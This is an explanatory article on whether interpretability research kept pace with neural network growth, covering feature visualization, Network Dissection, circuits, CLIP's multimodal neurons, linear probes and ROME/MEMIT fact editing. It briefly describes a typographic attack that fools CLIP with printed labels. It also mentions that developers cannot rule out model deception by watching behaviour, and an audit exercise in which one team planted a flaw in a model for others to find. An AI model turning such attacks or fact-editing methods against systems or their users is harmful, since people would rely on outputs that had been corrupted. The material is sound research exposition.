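# Whether interpretability research kept pace with the growth of neural networks

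## What grew, and what it would mean to keep pace

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, the programs behind image classifiers, chatbots and most other current AI systems. Engineers write the procedure by which a network learns, but not the rules it ends up following, so they can see that its answers are right without knowing how it reached them. Since 2012 these networks have grown by many orders of magnitude. Whether the explanations have kept pace depends on what one means by keeping pace.

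### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. A picture goes in as the brightness values of its pixels, and out comes, say, one score for each of a thousand kinds of object. In between, the calculation passes through a series of stages, the layers, and each layer contains many small units, the neurons. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. (Other rules exist for the last step, but this one is common.) In symbols, a neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ outputs

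max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

That output is the neuron's activation, and it changes with every input. The weights w and the constant b are parameters, which stay the same once training ends.

Parameters add up fast. A layer of 1,000 neurons that each take input from 1,000 neurons in the previous layer has a million weights and another thousand constants. Training sets them automatically. It starts from random values, compares the network's outputs with the desired ones over many examples, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

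Most current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each token's list, called the residual stream, runs through the whole network, and every layer takes its input from the list and adds its output back to it.

Two kinds of part do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions: for each token, a head calculates how much weight to give to each earlier token, and adds a correspondingly weighted mix of information from those positions to the stream. MLP layers (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) work on one position at a time. They are banks of ordinary neurons like the one above. Leaving out some rescaling, and writing x for the stream, one round of a typical transformer is

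x ← x + output of the attention heads
x ← x + output of the MLP layer

and a large model repeats this dozens of times. At the end, the stream at the last position yields a score for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again. With the text "The Eiffel Tower is in", for example, an MLP layer might add something to do with Paris to the stream at "Tower", and an attention head might carry it over to "in", where the next word is due. Whether a given model really does it that way is the sort of thing interpretability researchers try to find out.

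### How much the networks grew

Researchers usually measure a network's scale by its number of parameters or its training compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the network, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

AlexNet, the image classifier that won the 2012 ImageNet contest and turned the field towards large networks, had about 60 million parameters. The largest version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion, nearly 3,000 times as many as AlexNet.

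After that, public information about parameter counts is sparse. OpenAI never officially confirmed a size for GPT-4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, shows reported counts staying near 1 trillion for three years, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose them for several of their largest systems, so the flat line probably understates the growth. Microsoft did give a figure of 2.8 trillion for its MAI-Base-2, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). That total overstates how much of the model is used at once, because its "mixture of experts" design processes each input with only some of the parameters, in this case 80 billion, or about 3%.

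Compute is easier to follow, since outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the training run. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models (the most capable ones at a given date) has grown fivefold each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold a year. In an analysis of notable models from 2010 to May 2024, Epoch AI found that training compute grew four to five times a year, with some sign that it grew faster for the very largest models before about 2018 and slower afterwards.

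Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per training token gives the same answer (6 × 175 billion × about 300 billion). For GPT-4, released in March 2023, Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 70 times as much. The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI puts it at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 24 times its estimate for GPT-4.

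All of these estimates for closed models are inexact. The GPT-4 figure is based on the hardware and the duration of training, and is labeled "low-precision". The Grok 4 figure starts from public statements by xAI, which Epoch AI concedes are often vague. When a company hasn't made even such statements, researchers sometimes infer compute from a model's benchmark scores. Epoch AI tested this method on models of known compute, and its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. But compute rose about 1,700-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4, so even if that figure were three times too high, the increase would still be several hundredfold. The closed models that came after Grok 4 are a larger source of uncertainty, because some may have used more compute, in amounts that outsiders can't estimate.

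A developer can increase training compute without making the network bigger. By the rule of thumb above, training the same number of parameters on five times as much text takes five times the compute. Flat parameter counts alongside rising compute would fit that pattern, but too many counts are missing for anyone outside the companies to check. A bigger network gives interpretability researchers more parts to examine, while longer training may pack more into each part.

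### Why look inside, and why having every number isn't enough

Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* gives several practical reasons for wanting an explanation. Developers can't rule out deception by watching a model's behavior, because deception involves hiding. They can't list all the prompts that would get dangerous information out of a model, so they discover each one only by coming across it. In some trades, such as mortgage lending, the law requires reasons for a decision, which keeps opaque models out. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells language models and hopes to gain commercially from explaining them, so he isn't neutral about the value of interpretability.

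The description of the problem has wider support, however. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from several companies, universities and nonprofits, also starts from the observation that developers design the training process but in almost all cases don't understand the mechanisms it produces. Amodei borrows his colleague Chris Olah's phrase that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

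A developer can print out every parameter of a network, and every activation on any input, which is far more than a neuroscientist can get from a brain. But the printout isn't enough for understanding as Sharkey and colleagues define it. For them, understanding a network's decision-making means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling the network better. Someone with the printout can work out the output for any input, but only by running the whole network again. The printout doesn't show in advance which inputs will lead to trouble, or which of the billions of numbers to change if they do.

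Describing a network part by part is difficult because the parts an engineer would name don't seem to be the units in which the network works. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several kinds of input that look unrelated. A leading hypothesis, called superposition, is that this happens because a network stores more features (properties of its input) than it has neurons. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads have the same problem, and that some representations may spread over several layers. So a researcher has to find a better way to divide the network before describing what each piece does and testing the description. If the test fails, either the description or the division was wrong, and it may not be obvious which.

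Researchers also cannot simply guess a network's method from its results. A small transformer that learned modular addition (adding as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 gives 2) did it with a Fourier transform, a technique built on sines and cosines, whereas a person would add and wrap around. Even for this toy network, on a task that anyone can do in their head, researchers understood the strategy only in retrospect, as Sharkey and colleagues point out.

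The research that attempts this is called mechanistic interpretability. Older kinds of interpretability research had smaller aims. Some researchers built models simple enough to read directly, such as decision trees, and others worked out which parts of an input (which pixels of a photograph, for example) had most influenced a single decision. Mechanistic researchers try to work out how a network solves a whole class of problems, which is harder and, if they succeed, more useful.

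### Four measures of keeping pace

When someone claims that interpretability is catching up with AI, or falling behind, they could be talking about any of four quantities.

Reach is the size of the largest model on which anyone has run a method. It is the easiest to establish, provided the developer discloses the model's size, but also the easiest to overrate, because someone with enough computing power and access can run a method on a model without getting an explanation from it.

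Lag is the time between a model's release and its study. Because the compute used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year, a model that was at the frontier two years ago used about one twenty-fifth of the compute of the current one. The lag also varies among researchers. A team inside the company that built the model can start before release, while outsiders may have to wait for a comparable model whose parameters are public.

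Coverage is the share of the model's computation that the explanation accounts for. It is the measure closest to what most people would mean by understanding a model, but researchers have no agreed way to calculate it. One method is to count features. Amodei writes that Anthropic found over 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its mid-sized commercial models, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more. Those figures would put the share at 3% or less, but the billion is a guess, and a list of features doesn't show how the model gets from one to the next. Another method is to replace part of the network with the explanation of it and measure how much of the performance remains. The two methods may give different answers for the same model.

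An explanation is useful if it helps with a practical task, like finding a fault or predicting a failure. The fair comparison is with what people could do without looking inside the model. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others looked for it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how those teams would have done with ordinary testing alone. Amodei writes that there is "still a gap from abstract theory to practical value".

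The same piece of research can score very differently on these measures. Suppose a company releases a model with a trillion parameters, the largest anywhere, and within a week a team finds a direction in its residual stream that separates French text from English with 99% accuracy. When the team adds this direction to the stream, the model switches to French. The result is real, and its reach and lag could hardly be better. But if the model uses a billion features, the team has found only one of them, so coverage is close to zero. The team knows roughly where the feature sits, but not how the earlier layers calculate it or how the model picks the next French word, let alone how it writes a program or answers a medical question. A second team that spent the same week on a network of a few thousand parameters might explain nearly everything in it but score close to zero on reach.

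In the French case, the new detector's usefulness would depend on what the company needs it for. If the company wants to detect when its model switches languages mid-conversation, the detector is enough, but so is a short script that searches the output for common French words.

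## Image networks, from AlexNet to CLIP (2012–2021)

Image classifiers gave researchers their first chance to test whether a method that explains one network also works on its successors. These networks are relatively easy to study because a person can often guess what a neuron detects by looking at the images that activate it most.

AlexNet had eight layers and was trained on 1.2 million images. By 2015 the deepest well-known classifier had 152 layers, and by 2021 some networks had been trained on 400 million images. Parameter counts rose much less, at least in the networks that interpretability researchers studied. GoogLeNet, the 2014 network they used for much of their work, has 6.8 million parameters, about a ninth of AlexNet's total.

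### Running a network backwards

AlexNet is a convolutional network. Each neuron in its early layers takes input from a small patch of the picture, and the network applies the same weights, known as a filter, at every position. Each filter therefore produces a map of activations, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Researchers usually count such a map, or channel, as one unit. Between some layers, a max-pooling step shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small region.

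First-layer filters apply directly to pixels, so anyone can view them as small images. Filters in higher layers apply to the outputs of other filters, and their weights are hard to interpret by eye. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) instead traced activations back to the pixels. They showed a photograph to a network much like AlexNet, picked one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero. Then they undid the layers one by one. For each layer, they reversed any pooling by putting each value back in the position they had recorded for its maximum, set negative values to zero, and applied the layer's filters in flipped form. The result looked like a fragment of the photograph, showing the parts that had contributed most to the activation.

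They did this for the nine strongest activations of each unit they examined. Units in the second layer responded to corners and to edges between colours, and those in the third to textures such as mesh. Units in the fourth layer responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and those in the fifth to whole objects, such as keyboards. One fifth-layer unit responded to photographs that seemed to have nothing in common, but the reconstructions showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

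Zeiler and Fergus tested their reconstructions by sliding a grey square over a photograph and watching the activations. When the square covered the region that a unit's reconstruction had picked out, the unit's activity fell sharply. Their visualisations also showed that AlexNet's first layer had filters for very coarse and very fine detail but few for anything in between, and that its second layer had artefacts because the first sampled the picture too sparsely. They shrank the first layer's filters from 11 × 11 pixels to 7 × 7, halved the step between positions, and got a more accurate classifier. The explanation led directly to a better network, although it concerned the two lowest layers, where the patterns are simplest.

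*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) tried the method on a network without max-pooling and found no sharp, recognizable structure in the higher layers. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) objected more generally that the inventors of such methods typically judged the resulting pictures themselves, by eye.

### Drawing a picture from nothing

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, did without the photograph. They searched for the image I that maximizes

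S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c(I) is the network's score for a class c, such as "Pomeranian", ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets how much that sum counts. In training, the pictures stay fixed and the weights change. Here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. The computer starts from a blank image, works out how the score would respond to a small change in each pixel, and moves every pixel a little in the direction that helps:

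I ← I + η(∂S_c/∂I − 2λI)

The number η is the step size. The last term pulls each pixel towards zero, so a pixel keeps a strong value only if it adds enough to the score. Repeating this step many times is called gradient ascent. Simonyan and his co-authors maximized the raw score rather than the probability, because the probability of "Pomeranian" also rises when the scores of all the other classes fall, even if nothing like a dog appears in the image.

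They also showed that Zeiler and Fergus's backward pass is nearly the same calculation as this gradient, differing only in how it treats the step that sets negative values to zero. Unlike the backward pass, the gradient can be computed for a neuron in any layer.

To visualize a unit inside the network, researchers maximize its activation instead of the class score. Chris Olah and two co-authors did this throughout GoogLeNet in *Feature Visualization* (2017), usually maximizing a whole channel and starting from random noise. Google Research's blog post about the article, also titled *Feature Visualization* (2017), describes how the pictures progressed from edges to textures, then to patterns and parts of objects. An artificial picture can separate what excites a unit from what merely tends to appear alongside it. For example, if the photographs that activate a unit most all show dogs on lawns,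 they don't show whether it responds to the dog or the lawn.

Plain gradient ascent, however, mostly produces noise. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, and most combinations of values look nothing like a photograph. The search easily finds such combinations that strongly activate the unit. Olah and his co-authors traced part of the problem to pooling and to filters that skip positions, both of which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, but they could not fully explain it.

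Researchers address this problem with regularization, which pushes the search towards natural-looking images. Simonyan's λ term is a mild version. A stronger one penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, which removes noise but also some real edges. Another shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements can build up. Researchers can also restrict the search to images that a second network, trained on photographs, can generate. This gives the most lifelike results, but they may be weaker evidence about the network under study, because it can be unclear which parts of the picture come from the second network.

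A single picture can also mislead. One GoogLeNet unit produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the researchers generated several pictures at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, but all had fur. Photographs that activated the unit supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled fur. A computer can generate such pictures for every unit in a network, but a person still has to look at them, guess what each unit detects and check the guess.

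### Scoring units against a dictionary

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, took the person out of that step. They assembled a collection of pictures with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit k they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the collection. The area above that level in a picture is the unit's mask, M_k. They compared it with the area L_c that carries the label c:

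IoU = |M_k ∩ L_c| / |M_k ∪ L_c|

with both areas summed over the pictures. This "intersection over union" is 1 if the two areas coincide and 0 if they never touch. A unit counted as a detector of its best-matching concept if the score exceeded 0.04. That is a low bar: two areas of equal size need to share only about 8% of their pixels to reach it. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

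They had crowd workers check the labels for an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. The workers agreed with earlier human-written descriptions of 882 of the 1,376 units in its five convolutional layers. For those 882 units, the workers accepted the automatic label 37% of the time in the first layer and 71% in the last. A second group of workers accepted the human-written descriptions 82% and 91% of the time in those layers.

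The team then counted how many different concepts had at least one detector in each network's last convolutional layer. ResNet-152 had the most, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Bau and colleagues suggested that deeper networks allow more interpretability, but a deeper network isn't necessarily a larger one. ResNet-152 has about as many parameters as AlexNet, VGG-16 has more than twice as many as either, and GoogLeNet beat AlexNet with far fewer. The count also favours wide layers. ResNet-152 has 2,048 units in that layer and AlexNet has 256, so ResNet-152 had eight times as many chances to match a concept. In a longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also divided the number of concepts by the number of units, and VGG did best on that measure.

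Width alone didn't explain the number of concepts either. When the researchers tripled AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 units, many more concepts appeared, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few. Either AlexNet couldn't separate any more concepts, or more concepts wouldn't have helped it recognize scenes.

Another of their experiments bears on whether single neurons are worth studying. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a weighted blend of the old ones. A rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it, yet the number of distinct concepts the units detected fell by 80%. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the upper layers on both versions, accuracy was 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it. So the neurons of this network were much more meaningful than arbitrary directions,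 and a network's readability can't be inferred from its accuracy. Similarly, batch normalization, a common technique for speeding up training, raised AlexNet's accuracy slightly but markedly reduced the number of concept detectors.

Network Dissection needs only forward runs of the network, so it scales easily. People have to label the pictures, but the same set can be used for any number of networks. A unit that responds to something outside the 1,197 concepts gets a low score, even if what it responds to is clear, and a label doesn't explain how the network computes the unit's activation. Labels can also become outdated when a network is trained further. After Zhou and colleagues trained an object-recognition AlexNet further on scenes, only 139 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer kept their concept. One unit that had detected white dogs ended up detecting waterfalls.

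Labelling units one at a time also leaves out how they act together. In 2019 Shan Carter and colleagues at OpenAI and Google introduced activation atlases, which start from the combinations of activations that occur in practice. They ran a million photographs through GoogLeNet and recorded the activations of all the units in a layer at one random position in each photograph. They arranged these million lists of activations on a plane so that similar ones lay close together. Then they divided the plane into a grid, averaged the lists in each cell and made a feature visualization of each average. The result is a map of the layer that a person can scan, with animals in one area and vehicles in another. It revealed some odd associations, such as the network's reliance on noodles to tell a wok from a frying pan. An atlas gives an overview that thousands of separate pictures can't, but it doesn't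 show how one layer's contents produce the next's.

### Reading an algorithm off the weights

Some researchers turned to studying networks' weights. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a paper from OpenAI, examined InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, and made three claims that it described as speculative. The first was that a network's basic units are features, which correspond to directions in a layer's activations and often to single neurons. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand. The third was that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

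Their most thorough example was a family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds to curves at one orientation, and together they cover the full circle. Feature visualizations of these neurons showed curves, and so did the photographs that activated them most. The neurons also responded to artificial curves at the right orientation, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron's response gradually faded and the next neuron in the family began to respond.

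All of these tests treat the neuron as a black box, while the others used its connections. A curve detector gets much of its input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, through a 5 × 5 grid of weights for each pair. If the two detectors have similar orientations, the positive weights in the grid trace the curve, so the later neuron becomes active when short pieces of curve line up along a longer one. Earlier detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights there and suppress the later neuron. The neurons that receive the curve detectors' output respond to circles, spirals and other curved shapes, as expected.

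In the strongest check, described in *Curve Circuits* (2021), the researchers set the weights of an artificial version of the circuit by hand, following their account of the algorithm. Its neurons approximated the originals on synthetic curves over a range of radii and orientations. *Curve Detectors*, a companion article, reports that changing the colour, brightness and texture of synthetic curves made little difference to the neurons' responses. It also describes separate experiments in which the researchers classified images from the dataset and concluded that the neurons had no meaningful second function. However, Olah and colleagues couldn't exclude rare or weak responses to things other than curves, and they didn't know the role of many of the smaller weights.

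Higher up, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars. Its weights connect it to window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and to wheel detectors in the lower part, much as a programmer might have designed it. In the next layer, however, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, and that later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs because the two rarely appear together.

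Such mixing could account for a neuron that *Feature Visualization* described in 2017. It responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues add that it also responds to cats' legs. Its visualizations show whiskers and fur as well as shiny car bodies, so it isn't detecting a subtle property that cats and cars share. In 2020, neurons like this one looked like a serious obstacle to the whole approach. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can read them separately. Researchers offered a new interpretation of InceptionV1 in 2026.

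By mid-2020 the team estimated that it understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including around 80% of those in the early layers. This was high coverage for the field, but it took years, and Olah and colleagues write of "thousands of hours" spent on individual neurons. By then the network was six years old, and GPT-3, released the same year, had about 26,000 times as many parameters.

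If the universality claim were right, much of that labour would carry over to other networks. Olah and colleagues had also seen curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet, along with neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. They called this evidence anecdotal. It covered only a couple of simple features, and they hadn't shown that matching circuits produce them in each network.

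### Neurons that respond to words

In January 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images. It classifies an image by finding the description that fits best. Two months later, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI examined its neurons using feature visualizations and the images that activated each neuron most. In the last layers of the image network they found what they called multimodal neurons, which respond to the same idea in several forms. One responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider".

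The finding explained why CLIP may classify an apple as an iPod if someone sticks a paper label reading "iPod" on it. Similarly, dollar signs printed over a photograph of a poodle can make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank, because a neuron that responds to piggy banks also responds to symbols of money. An accuracy score on ordinary photographs wouldn't reveal this weakness, but anyone who had seen the neurons would think to test for it. This is some evidence that interpretability research is useful, though a tester could have found the same fault by chance with handwritten labels, without looking inside the network.

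CLIP also gave some reason to hope that networks would become easier to interpret as they grew. It had learned from several hundred times as many pictures as AlexNet, and its neurons seemed closer to human ideas. But Goh's team had selected the most striking examples, and nobody had yet measured whether the average neuron was any easier to understand.

### Asking people to predict

A fairer test is whether an explanation helps someone with no stake in it predict what a neuron will do. In 2021, Judy Borowski and colleagues published such experiments on GoogLeNet, as did Roland Zimmermann and an overlapping team. Both groups found that feature visualizations help people, but no more than a handful of ordinary photographs that activate the same neuron.

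Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the test to nine networks, from GoogLeNet to ConvNeXt-B, which has 89 million parameters. There were reasons to expect the newer networks to do better. A larger network has more units, so it might pack several features into one unit less often. Networks that learn from more data also make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they use features that people would recognize.

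The researchers drew 84 units at random from each network. A participant saw nine images that strongly excite a unit and nine that do the opposite, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The reference images were photographs in one version of the task and feature visualizations in the other. For each network and version, 63 crowd workers passed the quality checks, and every unit got 30 answers. Altogether, more than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 met all the criteria.

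With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs in the comparison, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer ViT, scored somewhat lower. CLIP-style training on 400 million images didn't raise the average either, although the later layers of those networks were easier to interpret than the early ones. Feature visualizations were consistently less helpful than photographs.

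Zimmermann and colleagues had trouble even making the feature visualizations. Earlier researchers had tuned the procedure on GoogLeNet, and their settings didn't transfer to the other networks, so the team had to search for new settings unit by unit. They found no method they trusted for the vision transformers, so they left that part of the test out.

The score of 80% also overstates how interpretable all of the networks are, because participants chose between two photographs from the extremes of each unit's range. For two networks, the researchers repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Performance fell steeply with photographs as references and almost to chance with feature visualizations. The participants had learned what activates a unit most strongly, which is only a small part of its behaviour, but later layers receive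 the whole range of its activations.

The study provides limited evidence about growth, because its largest network had only 13 times as many parameters as its smallest. A vision transformer with 22 billion parameters existed by then, but its developers hadn't released the weights. As Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge, the test also assumes that features line up with single units. If a larger network stored clearer features as combinations of neurons, the experiment would miss them. At the target wage, the participants' payment corresponds to about 11 minutes for some 50 tasks, so the results show what people pick up at a glance, which may be much less than an expert could learn in a day with one neuron. Even so, the study doesn't support Olah's conjecture that more capable networks become easier to read, at least at the level of single units. Nor does it contradict Network Dissection,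 which counted the different concepts in a layer, because that number can grow while the average unit stays just as hard to read.

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's units, roughly 7,000 by their count, would take more than 200,000 human responses and cost around $25,000, or about $3.50 per unit. At that price, the same test on the 30 million features that Anthropic later found in Claude 3 Sonnet would cost more than $100 million. Zimmermann's team released its data so that others could develop automatic measures to replace the human raters.

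## Probes and steering vectors in large language models (2016–2024)

Researchers working on language models often chose a property in advance, such as whether a word is a noun, and searched all of a layer's activations for it at once, which took less work than examining units one by one. Their main tool was the linear probe, a simple classifier that they trained on the activations without changing the network. Probes and the related steering vectors were meant to explain much less than circuit analysis, which is largely why researchers could apply them to models with billions of parameters years earlier.

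### Reading a property off a layer

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, worked with image classifiers. For a layer with activations h, their probe computes

softmax(Wh + b)

For each possible answer, the probe computes a score by taking a weighted sum of the activations, using one row of W as the weights, and adding a constant from b. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Training changes only W and b. Because the scores are linear in the activations, the probe does well only if flat boundaries can separate the answers.

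Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network. They trained probes at 16 points in ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, to predict what a picture shows. The error fell almost steadily, from 94% at the first point to 31% at the last. Information about the picture becomes easier for a linear classifier to use in later layers, even though those layers can't contain more of it than the earlier layers they are calculated from.

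### Syntax trees in BERT

BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, was trained to fill in missing words in ordinary text. ELMo is a slightly older language model with a different design. Neither was explicitly taught grammar, but Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, found a good approximation of sentence structure in both models' activations.

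Linguists draw this structure as a tree that connects each word to the word it depends on. The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". In the tree, "was" is one step from "chef" but four steps from "store", although "store" stands right next to it in the sentence. Hewitt and Manning's probe multiplies the activations of words i and j by a matrix B and takes the squared distance between the results:

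d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

"A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations" (2019) trained a linear transformation of a model's word vectors so that the squared distance between two words matched the number of steps between them in a syntax tree drawn by people. For each new sentence, the probe linked the words into the tree with the smallest total distance. Using the best layer of the larger version of BERT, it got 82.5% of the links right, compared with 59.8% for the same probe on a version of ELMo with an untrained layer and 48.9% for linking each word to the next. Reducing the transformed space from 1,024 dimensions to about 100 barely lowered accuracy, so the trees seem to take up only a small part of the activations.

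Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, probed several models for a wider range of properties. The models did well on syntax, but on tasks about meaning they were only slightly better than word representations that ignore context. Even the syntax results may depend partly on meaning. A probe could link "drank" to "coffee" because the words often appear together, without using grammar. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) found signs that syntax probes rely on such patterns.

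### Control tasks

A more general objection is that a probe has its own parameters, so it may learn the task instead of finding the answer in the network. If "dog" is always a noun in the training examples, the probe only has to recognize "dog" in the activations and memorize the label.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. The network can't have learned these labels, and a probe can get them right only by memorizing them word by word. They defined a probe's selectivity as

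selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe predicted real part-of-speech tags with 97.2% accuracy and randomly assigned tags with 71.2%, a difference, called selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons was slightly more accurate on the real tags, at 97.3%, but it did nearly as well on the random ones, at 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 neurons raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags.

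Control tasks also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe that memorizes.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control tasks are fair, since they assume that success with random labels is due to the probe alone, but the labels depend on the word and the activations contain information about the word. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with a measure of how compactly one can describe the labels given the activations. Researchers still use control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to check that probes on two open-weight models,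 with 7 and 8 billion parameters, pick up more than a token's position in the model's written reasoning.

Even a selective probe doesn't show how the earlier layers calculated the property it detects, or whether the later layers use it. Similarly, a thermometer on a computer's case may show accurately how hard the processor is working, even if no program ever reads that temperature. According to the review *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), researchers could recover syntax from BERT's activations but didn't find it directly in the attention weights.

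### Looking for truth without labels

Probes normally need labelled examples, which is a problem if the property is truth and nobody knows the right answers. Burns and colleagues proposed a method without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They wrote out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and trained a probe to give the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimize

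(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term pushes the probabilities to add up to 1, as they should if exactly one version is true. The second stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to both. Before training, Burns and colleagues removed the average difference between the "Yes" and "No" versions so that the probe couldn't simply detect the word "Yes".

But properties other than truth also hold for exactly one version of each pair. If every question also mentions somebody's opinion, a probe that detects agreement with that opinion satisfies the formula just as well. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the most prominent direction left in the activations may not be the one the researcher wants.

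### Editing facts

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change that information and see what happens. Meng, Bau and colleagues did this with GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They gave it prompts like "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and recorded all the activations. Next they added random noise to the words "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less likely. Then they ran the noisy prompt again, but restored a single recorded activation, and measured how much of the probability came back. This method, which they called causal tracing, is a form of activation patching, in which researchers replace an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another.

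Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream only at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. At that token, the middle MLP layers contributed much more than the attention heads, so Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers store facts.

They tested the idea by rewriting facts. Their method, ROME, treats a weight matrix W in one MLP layer as a lookup table. A list of activations k, the key, stands for the subject, and the product Wk is what the table returns. ROME finds a value v that would make the model answer "Paris" and changes the matrix to

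W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. Meng and colleagues estimated the matrix C from Wikipedia text. It describes the keys that usually occur and helps keep the edit from changing other facts. On a test of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the desired answer 99.8% of the time.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME to edit many facts at once by spreading the changes over several layers. They used the new method, MEMIT, on GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time. When they instead applied ROME to the same facts one after another, GPT-J did so 21.0% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that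 MEMIT edits made to GPT-J one after another also gradually began to damage other facts.

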